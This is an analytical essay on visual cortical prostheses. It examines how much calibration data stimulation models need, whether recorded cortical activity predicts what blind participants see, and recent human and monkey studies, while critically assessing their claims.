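Beyeler regards fitting the individual as the purpose of the work. "Ultimately, the device should adapt to the person," he told Herrick. The teams never meant a model of one man's cortex to transfer to anyone else, which is a good answer to the complaint that it won't. Beyeler's comment leaves open how much time each new user would have to spend on calibration and how often they would have to repeat it.

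Over the first user's 26 days of recording, the researchers averaged about 242 stimulations a day. At one every ten seconds, these would take about 40 minutes, so a faster schedule might have been possible.

Larger implants could make calibration much slower. Grani and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need at least 625 electrodes to read slowly and move around complex surroundings. If the data needed grew in proportion to the number of electrodes, calibrating 625 would take about 41,000 stimulations, or 169 days at the same pace. If it grew with the number of electrode pairs, calibration would take about 270,000 stimulations, or three years. The real requirement may well be lower, because neighbouring electrodes often have similar effects.

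Recording the responses removes one slow step because the computer can collect training data without asking the user what they saw after every pulse. Grani and colleagues found early signs that the recordings could also be used to set thresholds. For one electrode in a blind volunteer, a curve based on neural activity was almost identical to the curve based on the volunteer's answers. *A Simple and Accurate Model to Predict Responses to Multi-electrode Stimulation* makes a similar case for retinal implants, where testing combinations of electrodes by asking the patient would take too long.

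Data from earlier sessions could reduce the burden further. In *Robust Neural Stimulation Response Modeling Through Meta-Learning and Pretraining*, Bryan, Muir and colleagues (2026) used data from 40 sessions with two monkeys whose neurons they could activate with light. They trained a model on 20 sessions to adapt quickly to new ones, then calibrated it on the early part of each remaining session and tested it on the end.

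With 1,000 calibration examples, the pretrained model explained 39.7% of the variation in the later responses on average, compared with 16.7% for a model trained from scratch. Models trained from scratch failed almost completely in 16 of the 40 sessions, while pretrained models did so in one. With 5,000 examples, the average difference was small and could have been due to chance. Pretraining cut the data needed for the same accuracy by 50–90%. A model pretrained on one monkey worked about as well on the other as that monkey's own model did.

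A similar reduction would shorten the 26 days to between 3 and 13, but calibrating the *Neuron* network is harder. Bryan and colleagues kept the stimulation sites fixed within each session, so their model didn't have to learn the effects of thousands of electrode combinations. They also recalibrated it for every session. At their rate of five stimulations a second, 1,000 examples take just over three minutes, which a user might accept every morning. Several days of calibration would be acceptable only if the model then stayed accurate for months.

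## Predicting what the participant saw from his cortical activity

Calibration trains the forward model to predict which currents produce which cortical activity, but it doesn't show what the man sees when that activity occurs. In the two-electrode example, the exact answer gave the target response of (3, 2), and the calculation would have been the same whether he then saw a dot, a line or nothing.

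The forward model predicts the cortical response that a stimulation pattern evokes. A prosthesis must also get from that response to the percept, which is what the person sees. The array records only from neurons near its electrodes, while sight depends on far more of the brain, so two stimulation patterns could evoke the same recorded response but different percepts. The review *Playing the electric light orchestra* reports that strong stimulation of the cortical surface sometimes produces a second phosphene, mirrored across the horizontal midline of the visual field, possibly because the current spreads to a neighbouring region of cortex. If so, an array that covered only the first region would not record the activity behind the second phosphene.

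### What he reported

According to Herrick, the participant told the researchers whether he saw a phosphene and, in some experiments, described its shape, size, brightness and colour. DeepTech reports that he saw only points and patches of light or simple shapes, which is a long way from recognising objects or reading.

The recorded activity predicted his reports better than the stimulation settings did. According to UCSB Computer Science, this held for all four features he described. None of the accounts includes the size of the difference, so "predicted better" could mean a rise in accuracy from 60% to 62% or from 60% to 95%. The accounts also omit how many reports he gave and how the researchers turned a description of a shape into something a model could predict.

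### How to compare the two predictions

The usual method is to train two models on the same trials to predict what the person reported, one from the stimulation settings and the other from the recorded response. Researchers then test both models on trials left out of training. For a yes-or-no report, they can count correct predictions, and for a brightness rating, they can calculate the correlation between predicted and actual ratings.

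When the same stimulation has different effects, cortical activity has an obvious advantage as a predictor of what a participant saw. The reports below come from the ten identical pulse trains in the 2021 case, but the spike counts are invented.

| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes (invented) | 5 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
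| Saw a phosphene | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A model that receives only the settings has to give the same answer on all ten trials, so it can be right on at most six. A model that predicts a phosphene whenever there are eight or more spikes is right on nine, all except trial 5.

However, a model given only the trial number could have been right all ten times, because the four phosphenes came last. Anything that changes gradually during a session, such as alertness, can make the activity and the reports change together. Mixing the patterns and testing on held-out days reduce this problem, as they do for the forward model.

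The recorded activity could also predict the participant's reports better than the currents do even if it contains no extra information. A model that receives the currents has to learn a different threshold for each electrode, plus the interactions between electrodes, from a limited number of reports. The activity already reflects those thresholds and interactions, so a model that receives it might do quite well just by adding up the spikes.

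Two further tests would distinguish between these explanations. The first would check whether a model given both the settings and the activity predicts the reports better than a flexible model given only the settings. The second would replace the recorded response with the forward model's prediction of it, *r̂*, calculated from the settings and the pre-stimulation activity. If *r̂* predicted the reports just as well, most of the benefit would come from what the forward model had captured about this man's cortex, and measuring each response would add little. That would help designers, because *r̂* can be calculated before stimulation.

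### Prediction without cause

Stimulating V1 causes phosphenes, but that doesn't show which of the activated neurons contribute to the percept. The recorded neurons might only be active at the same time as neurons elsewhere that produce it. Alertness might make the recorded neurons fire more and also make the participant more likely to notice a faint phosphene. Seeing a phosphene might also affect the recorded neurons, since other brain areas send signals back to V1 and might do so more strongly once he has seen something.

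An experiment with magnetic pulses shows why more activity in V1 need not mean seeing more. *fMRI of Retina-Originated Phosphenes Experienced by Patients with Leber Congenital Amaurosis* describes how Meister and colleagues applied the same intensity of magnetic stimulation to 22 healthy people, only some of whom saw phosphenes. In later brain scans, those who had seen them showed more activity in areas beyond V1, such as V2 and V3, while the others showed slightly more in V1 itself. However, the scans measured responses to checkerboards, and the comparison was between different people, so the results are only indirect evidence about why the same person sees a phosphene on one trial and not on the next.

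Whether the recorded activity causes the percept hardly matters for calibration. If activity above a certain level reliably accompanies a phosphene, an engineer can use it to set the current. Causation matters much more when a search uses the activity as its target, because the search may find a stimulation pattern that drives the recorded neurons without producing the usual percept.

The researchers could use the forward model for a more direct test. They could look for two very different stimulation patterns that evoke the same recorded response, deliver both, and ask the man whether they look the same. They could also compare patterns with the same total current but different responses. If his percepts followed the responses in both cases, the recorded activity would be a much better guide to what a prosthesis should aim for, although unrecorded neurons could still be producing the percepts.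 The accounts of the *Neuron* study mention no such experiment.

### Two volunteers in the 2025 study

The Elche group had already linked recorded activity to percepts in *Neural correlates of phosphene perception in blind individuals*, published in *Science Advances* in November 2025. The researchers implanted a 4-millimetre-wide array of 100 electrodes in the visual cortex of two blind volunteers. The man in the *Neuron* study may have been one of them, so the two studies may not be independent.

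The researchers varied the current, the pulse frequency and the duration of stimulation, and recorded from the electrodes around the stimulated ones. Xing Chen of the University of Pittsburgh summarised three findings for Science Media Centre Spain:

- In both volunteers, activity was higher when they reported a phosphene.
- In one volunteer, phosphenes looked brighter when the pulses were more frequent or the trains longer, and activity was significantly related to brightness.
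- Both volunteers saw two separate phosphenes when about 300 milliseconds separated two trains. Activity correlated with whether they saw one or two.

An interval of 300 milliseconds allows about three distinct flashes a second. This suggests that quick changes at one spot would blur, however fast the computer chose the currents. A prosthesis might still be able to update its picture more than three times a second, since film also relies on separate images running together.

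The abstract concludes that the recorded activity can "accurately" predict subjective experience, but it contains no accuracy figure and doesn't compare the activity with the stimulation settings as predictors. That comparison matters because longer trains or higher currents would be expected to produce both more activity and more visible phosphenes. Activity and perception would then be correlated even if the activity added nothing to what the researchers knew from the settings. The *Neuron* study's main addition on this point is this comparison.

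The university's announcement goes further than the abstract, reporting that the volunteers recognised complex patterns, movements, shapes and some letters. But John Pezaris of Massachusetts General Hospital points out that the study examined individual phosphenes "rather than shapes or visual scenes". The abstract likewise covers thresholds, brightness and timing, and describes controlling percepts through recorded activity as a potential use.

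### What outside researchers made of it

Pezaris, the only one of Science Media Centre Spain's four experts to declare no conflict of interest, was among the most enthusiastic. Pezaris says the researchers appear to have solved the problems of measuring objectively what a given current does and of doing so for many electrodes without exhausting the patient. That conclusion seems too strong to draw from two people with six-month implants. Pezaris also asks for a larger group and notes that electrodes may lose effectiveness over several years. A single array of this kind would give something like blurry vision through a small tube.

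Chris Klink, whose laboratory collaborates with Fernández's but took no part in the study, pointed out that automatic calibration would spare users from answering questions, but they would still see many of the phosphenes. At the earlier estimate of 41,000 stimulations for a 625-electrode implant, someone could spend days watching meaningless flashes. Customers may be less willing to put up with this than the research volunteers were.

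Chen expects recordings to help clinicians find the lowest current that works, and thinks that control over brightness could make objects easier to recognise. Chen co-founded the neurotechnology company Phosphoenix, owns shares in it and has written papers with Fernández. Antonio Lozano called the results clear and robust but wanted to see them repeated in more people. Lozano works in Fernández's group and had Fernández as a doctoral co-supervisor, but was elsewhere during the experiments.

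### A blind participant's cortex and image-recognition networks

All these results concern predicting the percept from cortical activity. A prosthesis with a camera needs to do the reverse: start with an image and predict the activity that should represent it. Granley, Pogoncheff and colleagues (2024) explored in *Beyond Sight* whether networks trained to classify photographs could help.

The researchers used recordings from a blind person with a 96-channel array in V1. In each of 90 trials, they stimulated one of three electrodes for 167 milliseconds. The participant remembered the phosphene for three to five seconds and then, after a sound, tried to picture it again in detail. After every ten trials with the same electrode, the participant described and drew the phosphene, and a sighted researcher refined the drawing by talking with him. This produced nine drawings.

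The researchers ran each drawing through 69 image networks and recorded the activity of the networks' artificial neurons. For each network, they fitted a linear model that used this activity to predict the activity on each channel of the array, then measured how well the predictions correlated with the recordings on trials left out of the fit. They also tested whether trials that produced similar activity in the network produced similar activity in the cortex.

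The networks did better than a baseline calculated directly from the drawings for most measures of activity during stimulation. With ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the correlation for spiking activity averaged 0.518 over the first 200 milliseconds, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation. Networks that classified photographs more accurately, or better predicted activity in the visual cortex of sighted primates, tended to match the blind participant's activity better. This hints that V1 may retain some of its ordinary visual processing after blindness.

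The evidence is thin, however, because the 90 trials used only nine different drawings. All ten trials in a block share a drawing, so the drawings can't explain why the response varied within a block. The drawings may mostly have indicated which of the three electrodes had been active, so a baseline that used only the electrode's identity would be a stricter comparison.

Stimulation artefact is another possible explanation. Most of those first 200 milliseconds fell during the pulse train, when Granley and colleagues had to blank out parts of the signal and fill the gaps with a smooth curve. Any remaining artefact would differ between electrodes, as the drawings presumably did, so it could produce a correlation by itself. In the 200 milliseconds after the train ended, ResNet-50 still predicted some of the slower voltage rhythms but no longer predicted spiking activity. The response to stimulation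 may have faded by then, but leftover artefact would produce the same pattern.

The recall period avoids that problem because no current was flowing. A classifier trained on activity during recall identified the stimulated electrode with 97% accuracy from activity in the delay before recall, and with 88% accuracy from activity during stimulation. Chance accuracy would be about 33%, since there were three equally common electrodes. The cortex therefore seems to have held some trace of the phosphene while the participant remembered it, although slow drift between blocks could have helped the classifier. The image networks did much worse at this stage, and only one of the six measures of activity, a rhythm called beta, beat the baseline.

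### Steering what monkeys recognise

Researchers at EPFL in Lausanne, Switzerland, tried to get closer to object perception by modelling the inferior temporal cortex. This area comes late in visual processing, and its neurons respond to complex things such as faces. It has no simple map of the visual field that a designer could use to choose electrodes, so the researchers used a neural network to choose them.

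In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, the network's artificial neurons lie on a flat sheet, and training encourages neighbours to respond to similar images, as they do in the cortex. The researchers had recordings of two sighted macaques' responses to 4,000 images. They moved a simulated electrode array around the sheet until its responses best matched the real ones, which paired each real electrode with a place in the model. They could then simulate stimulation at that place, using

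$$\Delta r(d) = \min(r_{\text{base}} + \gamma f,\ r_{\max}) \cdot e^{-d/\lambda(I)}$$

where *d* is the distance from the electrode, *f* the pulse frequency and *γ* the increase in firing per unit of frequency. The base rate is 30 spikes a second, and the formula caps the rate at 200. The effect falls to 37% of its peak at a distance of *λ*, which grows with the current *I*.

For the test, the researchers generated series of seven images that changed gradually between two extremes, for instance by becoming more like what a particular site responds to. A monkey saw an image and chose which extreme it resembled. Collaborators in Amsterdam stimulated that site on some trials and measured how far the monkey's choices shifted.

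In the first experiment, the sites where the model predicted larger shifts tended to show larger shifts, with correlations of 0.58 in one monkey and 0.53 in the other. But the average shift was not significantly different from zero. In the second experiment, which had more candidate sites, choices shifted significantly in the intended direction (p = 0.043), but the model no longer predicted which sites would work best (a correlation of 0.09). Only one monkey took part in the second experiment because the other's recordings had deteriorated.

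Neither experiment showed both a reliable effect and a reliable prediction of its size. The researchers also didn't compare their results with those from randomly chosen sites and images, which they acknowledge they need to do. In EPFL's *AI brings object-level vision prosthetics closer to reality* (2026), Martin Schrimpf, who heads the laboratory, describes the model as "quite efficient" at predicting which stimulation would have a strong effect. Only the first experiment supports that description.

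Stimulating the cortex can test what causes a monkey's choices, whereas a correlation between activity and reports leaves the cause open. If a shift in those choices holds up against random stimulation, the stimulation must have caused it. But the monkeys were already looking at an image, and the stimulation only biased how they judged it. EPFL says the researchers cannot yet create the perception of an object from nothing, which is what a blind person would need. The most striking pictures in the work, in which a cat's tail turns into a second face, come from simulated stimulation of the network at 1,000 μA, and no monkey reported seeing them.

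### Which response stands for which image

Before a prosthesis can search for currents, it needs a function *h* that converts the camera's image into a target response *r\**:

$$r^* = h(\text{image})$$

In a sighted animal, researchers can learn *h* by showing thousands of images and recording the responses, as in the EPFL work. In a blind person, images don't evoke these cortical responses. The forward model doesn't supply them, because it was trained only on responses to electric current.

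One way round this is to skip the target response and aim directly for a percept. If a network *q* predicts the percept from cortical activity, the search becomes

$$\min_s\ \lVert q(f(s, x)) - p^* \rVert^2$$

where *p\** is a description of what the person should see, such as a bright spot of a certain size. The *Neuron* result makes this more plausible, since it shows that the activity contains usable information about the percept. But *q* has to learn from the person's reports, and these are slow to collect. *Beyond Sight* obtained nine drawings from 90 trials. At that rate, 4,000 drawings, to match the number of images the monkeys saw, would take 40,000 stimulations, more than six times the total in the *Neuron* study. The search could also exploit mistakes in two networks instead of one.

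Simulators could replace some of those reports. Fine and Boynton's virtual patient and the simulator by van der Grinten and colleagues predict phosphenes from general knowledge of V1, so they don't need responses to real images. But they output a picture, and neither predicts the activity that a particular man's array would record. Someone would still have to check the simulated phosphenes against what he sees.

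Another possibility is to base *h* on sighted brains, using an image network to estimate how a healthy cortex would respond. The estimate would have to be matched to the neurons around each of the blind person's electrodes, and the EPFL researchers used responses to real images for that matching. Granley and colleagues suggest that networks with a cortex-like layout might work without drawings. Someone who used to see could also imagine pictures while the array recorded, but the weak results from the recall period make this look unpromising.

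Using borrowed responses also requires assuming that the blind person's cortex still uses a code similar to that of sighted people. Fernández told Neuroscience News that in people born blind, the visual cortex takes on other functions and "there is no pre-existing code to communicate with". Even in people who lost their sight later, blindness may have changed the code, and electrodes may be unable to reproduce natural activity. The correct target activity would also change whenever the person's eyes moved, because phosphenes move with the eyes.

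A prosthesis may not need to reproduce natural sight to be useful. In *Percepts evoked by multi electrode stimulation of human visual cortex* (2022), stimulating several electrodes did not produce recognisable forms, but people could still use the pattern of phosphenes to make simple discriminations. Designers could therefore choose a small set of percepts that look clearly different and teach the user what each one means, such as a doorway or a person. The forward model could help find cortical responses that differ widely in the recordings, and the user could report whether the resulting percepts also look different. Such a code would need only a few dozen reliable percepts, but the user would have to learn it, and it could convey only what its designers had included.
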